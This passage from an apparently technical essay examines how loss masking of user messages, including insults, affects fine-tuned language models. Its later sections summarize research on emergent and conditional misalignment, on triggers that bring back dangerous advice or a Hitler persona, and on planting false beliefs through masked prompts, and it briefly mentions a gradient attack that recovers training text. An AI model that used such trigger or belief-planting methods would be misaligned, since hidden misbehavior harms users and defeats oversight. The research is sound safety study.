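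Chatterjee and colleagues also trained models on the prompts alone, with no loss on the replies. In many cases these models followed instructions better than the base model did. Learning to predict users can therefore change how a model behaves as an assistant, so training on an unmasked insult might also affect the assistant's replies.

#### Small differences and mixed results

Other comparisons have found little difference. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 synthetic math problems in nine languages. The model answered 39.4% of test questions correctly when trained without a mask and 38.7% when trained with one, a gap of 12 answers out of 1,750 (250 questions in each of seven languages). The gap was wider when English and French were excluded, with 31.8% correct without a mask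 and 29.7% with one. The researchers suggest that predicting the prompts helps a model learn languages it has seldom seen. This is plausible, but the masked model did better in Igbo and Hausa as well as in English and French.

Hugging Face got the opposite result with SmolLM3, its 3-billion-parameter model. Masking user turns usually improved scores by a few points, and most of all on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions. Hugging Face suspects that masking makes the model less likely to restate the prompt. Yet Chatterjee and colleagues found that the best prompt weight was higher on IFEval than on their other benchmarks, averaging 0.48. They used different models and data, so neither result may hold for other combinations of the two.

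The most recent of these comparisons comes closest to testing whether a model repeats text from its context. In *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?*, Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini (2026) trained a model to play film characters, each with a short biography in the prompt. One version had loss only on the character's final turn, and the other had loss on everything, including the biographies and the other character's lines. A second model then picked the character's biography from three candidates. It was slightly more accurate on the unmasked version's dialogues when it could see the other character's biography (84.0% against 83.1%), and the two versions tied at 78.2% when it could see only the dialogue.

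Occhipinti and colleagues also counted dialogues in which a character used a rare word from a biography. The unmasked version used words from the character's own biography in 2.9% of dialogues and the masked version in 2.7%, a difference of about 13 dialogues out of 4,375. The unmasked version used words from the other character's biography in 1.3% of dialogues and the masked version in 1.7%. Fine-tuning made much more difference than the mask. Before fine-tuning, the same model used words from the character's own biography in 42% of dialogues.

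These experiments tested whether models solve problems, follow instructions, write answers that a judge prefers or stay in character, and none was designed to measure hostility. The closest measures are the safety and helpfulness scores in the table above, which include results on ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. Loss on prompts raised these scores for four datasets and lowered them for three. But the scores also cover truthfulness and ethics questions, and they don't show whether a model would insult anyone. Shi and colleagues warn that training on toxic instructions may lead to undesirable outputs, but they didn't test this. A developer could therefore drop the mask because of better benchmark scores without knowing how that would affect the model's politeness.

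### What recent model reports say

The publisher Manning lists computing the loss on every reply and computing it on only the last reply as the two common choices, in its questions and answers about a textbook chapter on fine-tuning. Both exclude the user's messages from the loss.

Reports on recent models mostly describe masking user messages. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish model, states that the developers masked user instructions and control tokens. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports masking user turns and tool results. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil model, reports loss on assistant turns only, as do *Maistros* and *Pearl-Chat* for their models. *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes two versions of a coding model, both trained without loss on user messages. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports loss only on assistant tokens during fine-tuning, but no such restriction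 during the earlier mid-training stage.

Two reports apply the rule to more complicated losses. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA fine-tuned its model in two stages, both of which averaged the loss over output tokens only. The first stage gave every output token equal weight, and the second gave every conversation equal weight, which increases the influence of short replies. The model in *Motif 3* (2026) learns to predict not only the next token but also later ones, which can fall in the user's next message when the model is near the end of a reply. The developers exclude those predictions from the loss by counting a prediction only if its target token belongs to the assistant.

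Other reports are less clear. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists masking among the ways its fine-tuning differed from pretraining, but the passage doesn't specify which tokens were masked. The paragraph on fine-tuning settings in *Apertus* (2025), a report on a Swiss model, gives the batch sizes, learning rates and optimizer but doesn't mention a mask. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) explains how markers separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Those markers would make a mask easy to build, but the developers may not have used one. The lack of any mention of a mask is weak evidence of unmasked training, since developers may not mention a standard setting.

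*GLM-5* (2026) describes masking for another purpose. When an AI agent in the training data makes a mistake and then recovers, the developers keep the mistake in the text but exclude it from the loss. They want the model to learn to correct such errors without learning to make them. This relies on premise 3, that a model doesn't learn to imitate masked text, but also on the masked text affecting what the model learns from the tokens after it.

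The clearest exception is iLLaDA, a diffusion language model described in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026). Such a model learns to fill in hidden tokens throughout a text, while an ordinary language model predicts the next token. iLLaDA's developers call the hidden tokens "masked", so in their usage a masked token is one the model must predict. Developers of earlier diffusion models hid tokens only in the response during fine-tuning. iLLaDA's developers hid tokens in the prompts too, so the model also learned to predict users' words. They trained it on about 25 billion tokens of this data for twelve epochs. Researchers who want a model to play the user also compute loss on the user's turns, as in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

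Of these fourteen reports on assistant models, nine describe assistant-only loss, one describes loss on prompts as well, and four do not make clear whether user messages count toward the loss. It is therefore fair to say that documented fine-tuning usually masks user messages, though the fourteen reports are not a random sample. None covers the most popular commercial chatbots, whose developers have records of far more conversations with real users.

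The count also leaves out the many people who fine-tune published models. For them, the mask depends on their training software and on whether they notice when it fails. The team behind Qwen, a widely used family of open models, rejected patches that would have added the markers TRL needs to Qwen3.5's chat template. According to *What Broke & Why*, the team considers masking a job for the training software. Premise 2 is a reasonable default for a model whose training nobody has described, but Marks's experience suggests that even researchers who intend to train only on the replies should check.

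## How masked messages still change the weights

Even if a mask works perfectly, premise 4 still needs testing. It claims that text a model doesn't learn to imitate doesn't affect its weights. Researchers sometimes describe their methods as if this were true. According to *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026), gradients in its fine-tuning stage are "propagated solely through the response tokens". But the formula given there is the ordinary masked loss, which doesn't stop gradients from flowing back into the earlier messages.

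Masking a token removes its direct loss but not its influence, as Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *EKLAV*. They trained models to rank search results with another model's reasoning in the input and no loss on that reasoning. Later answer tokens still draw on the masked tokens, so the loss on the answer can send a nonzero gradient back to the masked positions. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study of memorization, OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) also note that input positions carry no loss but that their content still affects the updates to the weights.

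### How a reply reads an insult

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. A stack of layers then revises the vector. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately.

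In the attention step, the model multiplies each position's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys there and at all earlier positions, and turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. It then averages the values using those attention weights. So when the model predicts a word of the second reply in the hundred-token log, it compares a query with the key it computed from "idiot" and includes some of that word's value in the average.

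Training runs this calculation backward. *Reversed Attention* (Katz and Wolf, 2024) derives the equations. The correction to the value at "idiot" is a sum of errors from that position and all later ones, each multiplied by the attention weight its position gave to "idiot". The correction to the key raises or lowers the attention that later positions give to the word. In one example, GPT-2 XL read "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of", and the researchers computed the loss only on the next word, "Florence". In the part of the model they examined, the gradient pushed attention toward "Italy" and away from "France", although neither word was a target.

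All positions share these matrices, so correcting them also changes how the model processes other words. The correction also passes down through the lower layers at the insult's position to the embeddings of the insult's words.

### A calculation with one insult

In a toy version of this process, the model has to choose between two possible next tokens in the reply. Its score for the correct one is

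z = a · w · e

Here e is a single number representing the insult's embedding, w is a weight that turns embeddings into values, and a is the attention from the reply to the insult, which stays fixed for simplicity. The probability of the correct token is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Let a = 0.5, w = 1 and e = 0.4. Then z = 0.2 and p = 0.55, so the loss is 0.60 nats. The gradient of the loss with respect to z is p − 1 = −0.45. To get the gradient on e, multiply by how much z changes when e changes, which is a · w:

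gradient on e = −0.45 × 0.5 × 1 ≈ −0.225

A training step with a learning rate of 0.1 subtracts 0.1 × (−0.225) from e, so the insult's embedding moves from 0.4 to about 0.4225 even though the insult carried no loss.

The weight w changes too. Its gradient is −0.45 × 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.09, so the same step raises it from 1 to 1.009. Suppose instead that the user had typed a polite word with an embedding of −0.4, and the assistant had given the same reply. The score would be −0.2, the probability would be 0.45, and the step would lower w to 0.989. This is a counterexample to premise 4, because the shared weight moves in opposite directions depending on a word that carries no loss, even though the target and the mask are the same.

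Freezing the embeddings, as developers often do when they fine-tune with LoRA, wouldn't change this. The number e would stay at 0.4, but the trainable weights that correspond to w would still change. Blocking the gradient at the edge of the reply wouldn't be enough either. The error p − 1 is −0.45 after the insult and −0.55 after the polite word, so even the weights that the model applies at the reply's own position would change by different amounts.

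But the effect can be very small. If the attention on the insult, a, is 0, the gradient on e is also 0. If the model already gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the gradient on e shrinks from −0.225 to −0.005. A masked insult should therefore affect the weights most when the reply depends on it and the model would not have predicted that reply.

### Which parts of the calculation the loss reaches

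Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, offer a useful way to sort out the full gradient. Imagine that every position in the text has its own copy of the weights. The gradient on the real, shared weights is the sum of the gradients on all the copies. With a loss mask added, their formula becomes

gradient = Σ mⱼ · ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, over all pairs of positions with i ≤ j

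where θᵢ is the copy at position i, ℓⱼ is the loss on the prediction the model makes at position j, and mⱼ is 1 if that prediction is of an assistant token and 0 if it isn't. When i and j are equal, the term trains a position to make its own prediction. When i is smaller than j, the term trains an earlier position to be useful for a later prediction.

Masking removes every term in which the model predicts a user token but keeps those in which i is in the user's message and j is in a reply. In the hundred-token log, each of the 12 tokens in the opening message is context for all 70 targets, and each of the 18 tokens in the second message is context for 40. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) likewise explain that training adjusts the internal states of masked toxic words only to help predict the unmasked words that follow.

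Some parts of the calculation do get no gradient at all. When the model has read "you are an", no correction goes to its scores for the next word, so nothing rewards it for expecting "idiot". Most of the top layer's work at user positions gets no correction either. Later positions use only the keys and values from that layer. The query and the feed-forward step affect nothing except the prediction that the mask excludes. (The last position before a reply, usually the marker that opens the assistant's turn, is different, because the model predicts the reply's first token there.)

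In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) observed this pattern in GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. They gave the models 100 prompts and computed the loss on a single token after each prompt, which is equivalent to masking everything else. The gradient on a feed-forward matrix is a sum with one term for each prompt token, so its rank, the number of independent directions it contains, shows how many tokens contributed. The rank equalled the number of prompt tokens more than 98.5% of the time in every layer except the last, where it was 1.

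Most, but not all, of those contributions were close to zero. For the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", the researchers made "Paris" the target. In a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, the correction was 0.165 both at "Messi" and at "for", where the model makes its prediction. At the other tokens it ranged from 0.026 to 0.067. The correction at an insult might be large, like the one at "Messi", if the assistant responds to the insult, or small, like the one at "plays", if the assistant only repairs the formula. These figures are also raw gradients, which developers' usual optimizers rescale before changing the weights.

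Wu and colleagues trained models without the terms with i smaller than j to test how much those terms matter. They began with an artificial task in which the model does best if it computes numbers at one position for use at later ones. Losses were between 0.003 and 0.096 with ordinary training and between 0.97 and 1.26 without those terms. A model that always answered zero would have scored 1.26. On ordinary text, removing the terms did little harm to small models such as GPT-2, but the harm grew with size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. Those models had loss on every token, however, so they could still learn from the prediction at each position. Under a mask, the model can learn from a user's words only through later predictions, so the result on ordinary text is weak evidence of how much removing the terms would hurt in that case.

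### Evidence that the signal can matter

Some training methods depend entirely on gradients that reach tokens without loss. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) froze all of a model's weights and trained only a few artificial embeddings added to its input. These embeddings were never targets, so their gradients came only from the loss on the answers. For models with billions of parameters, this method performed about as well as training the whole model. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) also freezes the model, and trains keys and values to stand in for long documents.

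Such methods train only a few vectors, so they show that the gradient can train them through this path, but not how much an ordinary user message changes a model. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes artificial embeddings as a weaker tool than LoRA because the gradient has to cross every layer before it reaches anything trainable, whereas LoRA has trainable weights in each layer.

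The gradient can even reveal exactly which words were in the context. In federated learning, several organizations train a shared model by exchanging gradients instead of text, in order to keep the text private. *DAGER* (2024) describes an attack that recovers the text from those gradients. The gradient on an attention matrix is a mixture of the input tokens' vectors, so an attacker who has the model can check whether the embedding of each token in the vocabulary fits the mixture. The attack recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly. It worked even when the only loss was on a label such as "positive" or "negative", so none of the recovered words had been a target. An insult in a masked message can therefore leave a detailed trace in the gradient of a single step. However, the attack doesn't recover text from the final weights, which combine a great many steps.

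Singh and colleagues found that masked text can also change what a finished model does. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to rank tables by how well they answered a question, with loss only on the ranking. They trained one version with a masked chain of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 in its prompts and another without it, then tested both without it. The version trained with the masked reasoning scored higher on all eight benchmarks, by 0.5 to 17.8 points out of 100 and by about 5 on average.

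Both versions learned to produce the same kind of target, so the difference between them is strong evidence against premise 4. An insult would probably make a much smaller difference, because the reasoning usually ended by stating the correct ranking, which made it far more relevant to the target than the word "idiot" is to a spreadsheet formula.

### An insult that nobody answers

Premise 4 is exactly right in one common situation, when the conversation ends with a user message that gets no reply. Suppose the user adds 10 tokens of abuse to the end of the hundred-token log and gets no reply. No target depends on those tokens, and every term in the formula above that involves their positions has a mask entry of 0. Katz and Wolf's equations give the same result, because the correction at a position comes only from errors at that position and later ones, which are all zero here. The gradient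 would be identical whether the message was mildly rude or vicious.

Without a mask, those 10 tokens are targets like any others. At the 3.0 nats per user token assumed earlier, they would add 30 nats to the log's unmasked loss of 160, and training would make the model more likely to write them in a user's turn. Masking a parting insult removes all of its effect on the weights. Masking makes less difference to an insult that gets a reply, because that insult still affects the weights as context.

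With masking, a furious final message has no influence on the weights because no assistant reply follows it, even though a mild jibe earlier in the conversation has some. If the user continues the same conversation the next day, the furious message becomes context for the assistant's next reply and starts to influence the weights.

The exception assumes that next-token prediction is the only loss. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) describes a method that drops selected tokens from the usual loss and applies a different one to them. This second loss keeps the model's predictions close to those of a reference model and discourages overconfidence. If a developer applied it to a user's parting insult, the insult would affect the weights. But the model wouldn't learn to write the insult, because the second loss doesn't depend on which word the user typed next.

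### Effects on writing the insult

The gradient changes how the model processes insults, and it can also change how likely the model is to generate them, even if no insult is ever a training target.

As in the earlier four-token example, training on each target lowers the score of every word the assistant didn't use there, in proportion to the probability the model gave that word. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.02 to opening its second reply with an insult, but the reply in the log opens politely. Training then lowers the insult's score in proportion to 0.02. If the probability were one in a million, the change would be negligible.

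Training on a civil reply to an insult therefore teaches the model not to insult the user back, and the effect is strongest in a model that was likely to do so. This directly lowers the probability of insults only in the assistant's turns. In a user's turn, the model may still predict them because of what it learned in pretraining.

Reading and writing are more closely connected in models with tied embeddings, which use one table both to look up input tokens and to score possible output tokens. To score "idiot" as the next word, such a model multiplies its final vector by the embedding of "idiot". In the toy example, a single number h stands for the final vector, so the score is h · e. If h is 2 at some position, the change in e from 0.4 to 0.4225 raises the score from 0.80 to 0.845 and the odds of writing "idiot" by about 5%. If h is −2, the odds fall by about as much. Learning to read the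 insult therefore also changes how likely the model is to write it, and the sign of h at each position determines whether the odds rise or fall, regardless of whether the insult would be appropriate there.

This mostly applies to smaller models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, report that the Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie their embeddings and that those with 8 billion or more do not. OLMo 3 and DeepSeek-V3 don't tie theirs either. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 among the models with tied embeddings. In a model without tying, "idiot" has separate rows for reading and writing, and the gradient that comes back through attention reaches only the reading row. It can still affect writing indirectly, through the layers in between.

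Lopardo and colleagues also found that the writing side dominates the shared table early in pretraining. After they aligned the tables, the tied table of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model resembled the output table of an untied version (average similarity 0.72) more than its input table (0.53). In masked fine-tuning, the reading side may account for more of the change for an insult, because insults are rarely targets there and the writing side gives them little more than the small downward pushes described above. The study didn't test this.

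### A changed model need not be a hostile one

Premise 4 is false for any insult that the assistant answers. Even with a perfect mask, the final weights will almost certainly differ from what they would have been had the user been polite.

Even a misplaced comma in a masked message can change the weights, and a hostile message doesn't necessarily make the model more hostile. In the toy example, the step made the assistant's logged reply, which is civil, more likely after the insult. Whether a model can also learn to repeat masked text is a separate question. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that fine-tuning could make a model more confident about names that appeared only in its inputs, though the results varied between models and kinds of data.

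The gradient also isn't evidence that the insult hurt the model. Training software computes it from a stored log, usually long after the conversation, and uses the same arithmetic for an insult as for a thank-you. People who think a model can suffer may be right to worry about abuse, but they need evidence other than a change in its weights.

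## What the model learns from a reply depends on the message before it

Because the masked loss scores each assistant token given everything before it, masked fine-tuning never teaches a reply by itself. It raises

p(reply | earlier messages)

The model learns from the hundred-token log to write a corrected formula after a message that contains a broken formula and an insult. The loss on this log doesn't specify what the model should write after any other message, including one with the same broken formula and no insult.

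Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model only on conversations in which the user insults the assistant and the assistant answers curtly. A model that is curt to everyone could have the same loss on this data as a model that is curt only to people who insult it. Only experiments can show which kind of model the training tends to produce, and the most useful experiments keep the replies fixed and change the masked text before them.

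### The same insecure code for a different reason

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations in which a user asks for help with Python and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without any warning. The models then gave dangerous advice, lied and praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code. In a control dataset, the assistant gave the same replies, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this dataset did not become broadly misaligned.

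In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that in earlier work, GPT-4o trained on the original insecure-code data gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, or 65% when the test prompts resembled coding tasks. They also trained new models on the control data. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When they added a note about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, the rate rose to 7.1%. With the note, one model answered a question about gender roles by saying that women belong in the kitchen. The note alone did not cause the increase, because models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without it. GPT-4o trained on the control data stayed at 0.3% even with the note.

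A legitimate request therefore greatly reduced the spread of bad behavior, though in GPT-4.1 some of that behavior still appeared after requests of the same kind. The models also still learned to write insecure code. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that models trained on the control data wrote it about as often as models trained on the original data.

Dubiński and colleagues trained these models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which by default trains on the assistant's messages, so the loss probably excluded the users' requests. If it included them, part of the difference could come from learning to write two different kinds of request. Experiments on open models avoid this problem because the researchers set the mask themselves.

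### Prompts that keep a habit from spreading

Tan and colleagues' method, inoculation prompting, works in a similar way. They add a sentence to the training examples that asks for the behavior they don't want, train as usual, and leave the sentence out when they test the model.

In their clearest demonstration, the researchers trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math problems with answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. They computed loss only on the assistant's replies and used a different system prompt for each copy. They then gave all three copies a new prompt that asked for concise answers and mentioned neither Spanish nor capitals.

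| Masked system prompt during training | Test answers in English capitals | Test answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 2% | 0% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 96% |

The first copy learned both habits. The second mostly answered in English capitals, and the third answered in Spanish with ordinary letters. None of the training answers was in English or in ordinary letters, so the difference came from a single sentence that was excluded from the loss. The effect was weaker without the request to be concise, when the second copy answered in English capitals only 35% of the time. This is direct evidence that masked text can determine which parts of a reply a model carries over to other conversations.

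The effect depends on the prompt's content. When GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code, the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated broad misalignment, and a longer prompt about subtle errors in code also worked. A very similar prompt that described a model writing code, but did not mention errors, had no such effect, and neither did a meaningless string.

What a model learns from a reply also depends on what it already associates with the preceding message. Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with "You are Alice" as the system prompt, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. A model that had skipped the first stage answered in German as Bob, because it had not already learned to associate Alice with German.

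Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt makes the reply less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested such prompts in four settings. In one, they rewrote the training prompts to request code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. Across their experiments, the prompts that drew out the unwanted behavior most strongly before training also did the most to keep the model from learning it, which fits Tan and colleagues' explanation.

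### Triggers that nobody chose

A habit that doesn't appear in ordinary tests may still appear after certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt and then tested it with harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Several of these prompts produced misaligned answers, but not in the original model or in one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues found that even "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back.

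The cues a model learns from a prompt's wording can be hard to guess from its meaning. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, and added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In the runs where this worked, the model almost never called itself Hitler without a system prompt, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without one. With the training prompt, it did so nearly 100% of the time. Some models trained with the prompt also did so often when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

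Mixing in ordinary data can produce the same pattern without any special prompt. When GPT-4o was trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. In a third dataset, recipes contained poison only if they also contained fish. After training on a mixture with 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

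Dubiński and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that ordinary data mostly undoes the general change. Abuse makes up a small part of chat logs, so tests with polite questions could easily miss anything bad a model learned from the replies to abuse. Dubiński and colleagues still saw some misalignment with 5% insecure code, but the share of harmful replies in chat logs may be smaller. Zeng and colleagues estimated that about 0.9% of user turns mistreated the assistant, and most replies to those turns may have been harmless.

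### A marker with a meaning learned in advance

Ordinary words bring associations that researchers don't control. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, avoided this by adding a new token, used as a marker, to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA. They midtrained the model on about 300 million tokens of invented documents in which AI assistants behaved dangerously when the marker was present and safely otherwise. After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations in which the assistant gave risky medical, financial or sports advice. They included the marker in every system prompt and computed the loss only on the assistant's replies.

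When tested without the marker, the model gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a baseline that skipped the special midtraining. On broader misalignment tests, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. Adding the same phrases to the system prompts of a model without the midtraining did not help. Documents that tied the marker to something harmless, such as relating every question to baking, reduced misalignment less. So most of the benefit on risky advice came from what the documents taught the model about the marker, although a distinctive context seems to have helped somewhat.

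The researchers also rewrote the risky advice in German, in capitals, in Shakespearean English and in verse. In conversations without the marker, the model still used these styles to varying degrees, but much of the risky advice did not carry over. As in the Spanish experiment, some features of a reply spread more than others.

The separation was far from complete. With the marker in the test prompt, misalignment returned to about the baseline's level. Without the marker, a plain English prompt that put the assistant in "quarantine mode" raised the rate of risky advice from 0.21 to 0.51. "Simulation mode" raised it to 0.43 and "sandbox mode" to 0.38. None of these prompts had this effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice. The method also worked poorly on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results at 550 billion. Simple inoculation prompting was better at preventing risky advice.

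O'Brien and colleagues compared two models trained with the same data and settings but different loss masks. During midtraining, nearly every token was a target for the first model, but the mask excluded the marker, so the model read it thousands of times without learning to write it. The second model was trained to predict the marker too. Both were equally safe before fine-tuning on risky advice. Afterward, when tested without the marker, the first model was "markedly safer". The researchers write that the mechanism is poorly understood.

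In this experiment, loss on a token affected both how readily the model wrote that token and how well the token later confined a habit. Loss on users' insults might therefore change how a model behaves after an insult, as well as whether it writes one. One experiment with an invented marker is too little evidence to predict whether the effect would be good or bad.

### Masked facts, and when belief spreads beyond them

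In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used thousands of different masked texts. Each training example began with a false claim inside a tag (for example, that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared), followed by a document that treated the claim as true. They computed the loss only on the document. They wanted the trained model to treat any claim in the tag as something it knew.

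They tested Qwen3-8B on claims that were not in its training data, and counted how often it acted on a claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The model had learned a general relation between the masked tag and the text that follows it, and could apply that relation to new claims. Similarly, a model trained on replies to some insults might learn how to answer insults it has never seen.

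This method works as intended only if the model does not believe a training claim when the tag is absent, and that depended on the learning rate. With the tag, the model believed the claims equally at all three rates that Sutradhar and Roger tried. Without the tag, belief stayed at the untrained model's level only at the lowest rate. At two and four times that rate, the model came to believe the claims even without the tag.

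When the training data contained only documents, a low learning rate was not enough to prevent belief without the tag, which was 0.56 at the lowest rate and 0.67 and 0.77 at the higher ones. The researchers dealt with this by adding ordinary instructions, some with no tag and some with an irrelevant claim in the tag, and using the original model's answers as the targets. These examples showed the model when the tag should make no difference. Chat examples made up only 5.6% of the main training set.

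How far the belief spread depended on the size of the training steps and on whether there were contrasting examples. Masking doesn't explain the differences between these runs, because the tag was masked in all of them.

### Training on replies alone

*Response Tuning* (2024) dropped user messages from fine-tuning and trained models on replies alone. The resulting models still followed instructions, which seems to suggest that the user's messages hardly matter.

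This is good evidence that a model doesn't need users' messages during fine-tuning to learn to answer them. It has already seen many questions with answers in pretraining, so fine-tuning mainly has to show it what an assistant's replies look like. But a model can follow instructions well and still have picked up an unwanted habit. The three copies in the Spanish experiment learned from the same answers, and they might have scored about the same on a math test.

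Tan and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with and without the inoculation prompt. They found no significant difference on GPQA or MMLU, two tests of knowledge and reasoning, although the prompt had nearly eliminated the models' broad misalignment. Masked text can therefore have little effect on a model's abilities but a large effect on when it shows a particular behavior. *Response Tuning* provides evidence about abilities, whereas the question about abuse is mostly about behavior.

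### The same curt reply after an insult and after a polite question

None of these studies included users abusing the assistant, so what follows is inference. Suppose that two logs contain the same curt reply, "Column B is text. Convert it," but the user had called the assistant useless in one and asked politely in the other. If the user's messages are masked, the training targets are identical. A toy calculation shows how the model could still learn different things from the two logs.

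Let the model's score for a curt reply, in log-odds, be

score = g + s

where g is its general tendency to be curt and s is an adjustment for the kind of message it has just read. The gradient is the same for both, so each training step raises them by equal amounts. Suppose that before training, the probability of a curt reply is 0.30 after an insult and 0.02 after anything else, and that training continues until the probability in the training context reaches 0.90.

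After the insult, the score has to rise by 3.04, so g rises by 1.52. After the polite question, the score has to rise by 6.09, so g rises by 3.04. The last column of the table gives the probability of a curt reply to a neutral message, which did not appear in training. If the developer deletes the user's message, there is no context for s to describe, so g has to account for the whole change.

| Message before the curt reply in training | Probability before training | Rise in g | Curtness after a neutral message |
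|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.30 | 1.52 | 0.02 → 0.09 |
| Polite question | 0.02 | 3.04 | 0.02 → 0.30 |
| None | 0.02 | 6.09 | 0.02 → 0.90 |

In this example, the model learns less general curtness from a curt reply when the reply follows an insult. The insult already makes a curt reply fairly likely, so the model has less to learn, and the insult accounts for half of what it learns. After a polite question, the same reply is good evidence that the assistant is curt with everyone. Inoculation prompting and the insecure-code control would lead us to expect this difference.

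The numbers are invented, and training a real model would not necessarily divide the change equally. The contrast also depends on training until the reply is likely. In a single small step, the push on the score would be 0.70 after the insult and 0.98 after the polite question, a much smaller difference.

The analogy is even weaker on starting probabilities. Inoculation prompts ask for the unwanted behavior or describe it, whereas an insult asks for nothing. Insults often provoke curt answers in human writing, so a base model may well give a curt reply a higher probability after an insult than after a polite question, but a chatbot that has learned to stay civil may not. A developer could check this before training by measuring the probability of the curt reply after each message.

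Real training data would also contain many polite conversations with friendly replies. These would push g back down and leave the adjustment for insults mostly unchanged, much as ordinary examples kept false beliefs tied to the tag. The model would most likely end up curt only when insulted. But a user who is frustrated but civil, or who pastes in a rude email and asks for help answering it, could also get a curt reply, since prompts that merely resembled the training prompts set off misbehavior in the experiments.

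In the original hundred-token log, the assistant stays calm. The same reasoning suggests that learning this reply could make a model calmer in other conversations too, if it would have predicted a retort. Abuse in the logs could then benefit later models, if the assistant answered it well.

The calculation also shows a risk in deleting insults from the training data while keeping the replies, as a developer who worries about abuse might do. This probably does little harm if the replies are good. But if some of them are curt or groveling, the model no longer sees the context that explained them and may learn to be curt or to grovel in general. Tan and colleagues mention a related case, in which removing the explanatory context from training data made a model cheat more on its tasks. The developer can avoid this risk by deleting the bad reply along with the insult, or by leaving the reply out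 of the loss.

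## Whether a model can reproduce messages it was never trained to predict

A masked message can affect how a model replies, but according to premise 3, the model doesn't learn to write such messages itself because they carry no loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) relies on this assumption when it explains masking, and so does *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which warns that loss on prompts can make a model memorize them.

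A model trained without loss on prompts may still memorize something about them. Training on the replies changes weights that the model also uses to predict user messages, so it could accidentally make some of those messages more likely. The model might then repeat a user's sentence word for word, or write new messages that resemble users' messages in topic, phrasing or rudeness. Most studies of memorization test for word-for-word repetition.

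### How researchers measure memorization

The obvious test, letting the model write and checking whether the sentence appears, can miss a weak memory. Training could make an insult a thousand times more likely and still leave it too rare to show up in a few hundred samples.

Researchers get a more sensitive measure by planting an invented secret, called a canary, in the training data. If the secret is a random four-digit code, they can rank all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the trained model gives them. A code with rank r has an exposure of

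exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(r)

The exposure is 13.29, the maximum, if the true code ranks first, and 6.64 if it ranks hundredth. If a model has learned nothing about the codes, the true code's rank is random, so its median rank is about 5,000 and the median exposure is about 1. A code can rank first and still be unlikely to appear in the model's output, because the model may assign more probability to text that isn't a code.

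### Secrets that the model can copy

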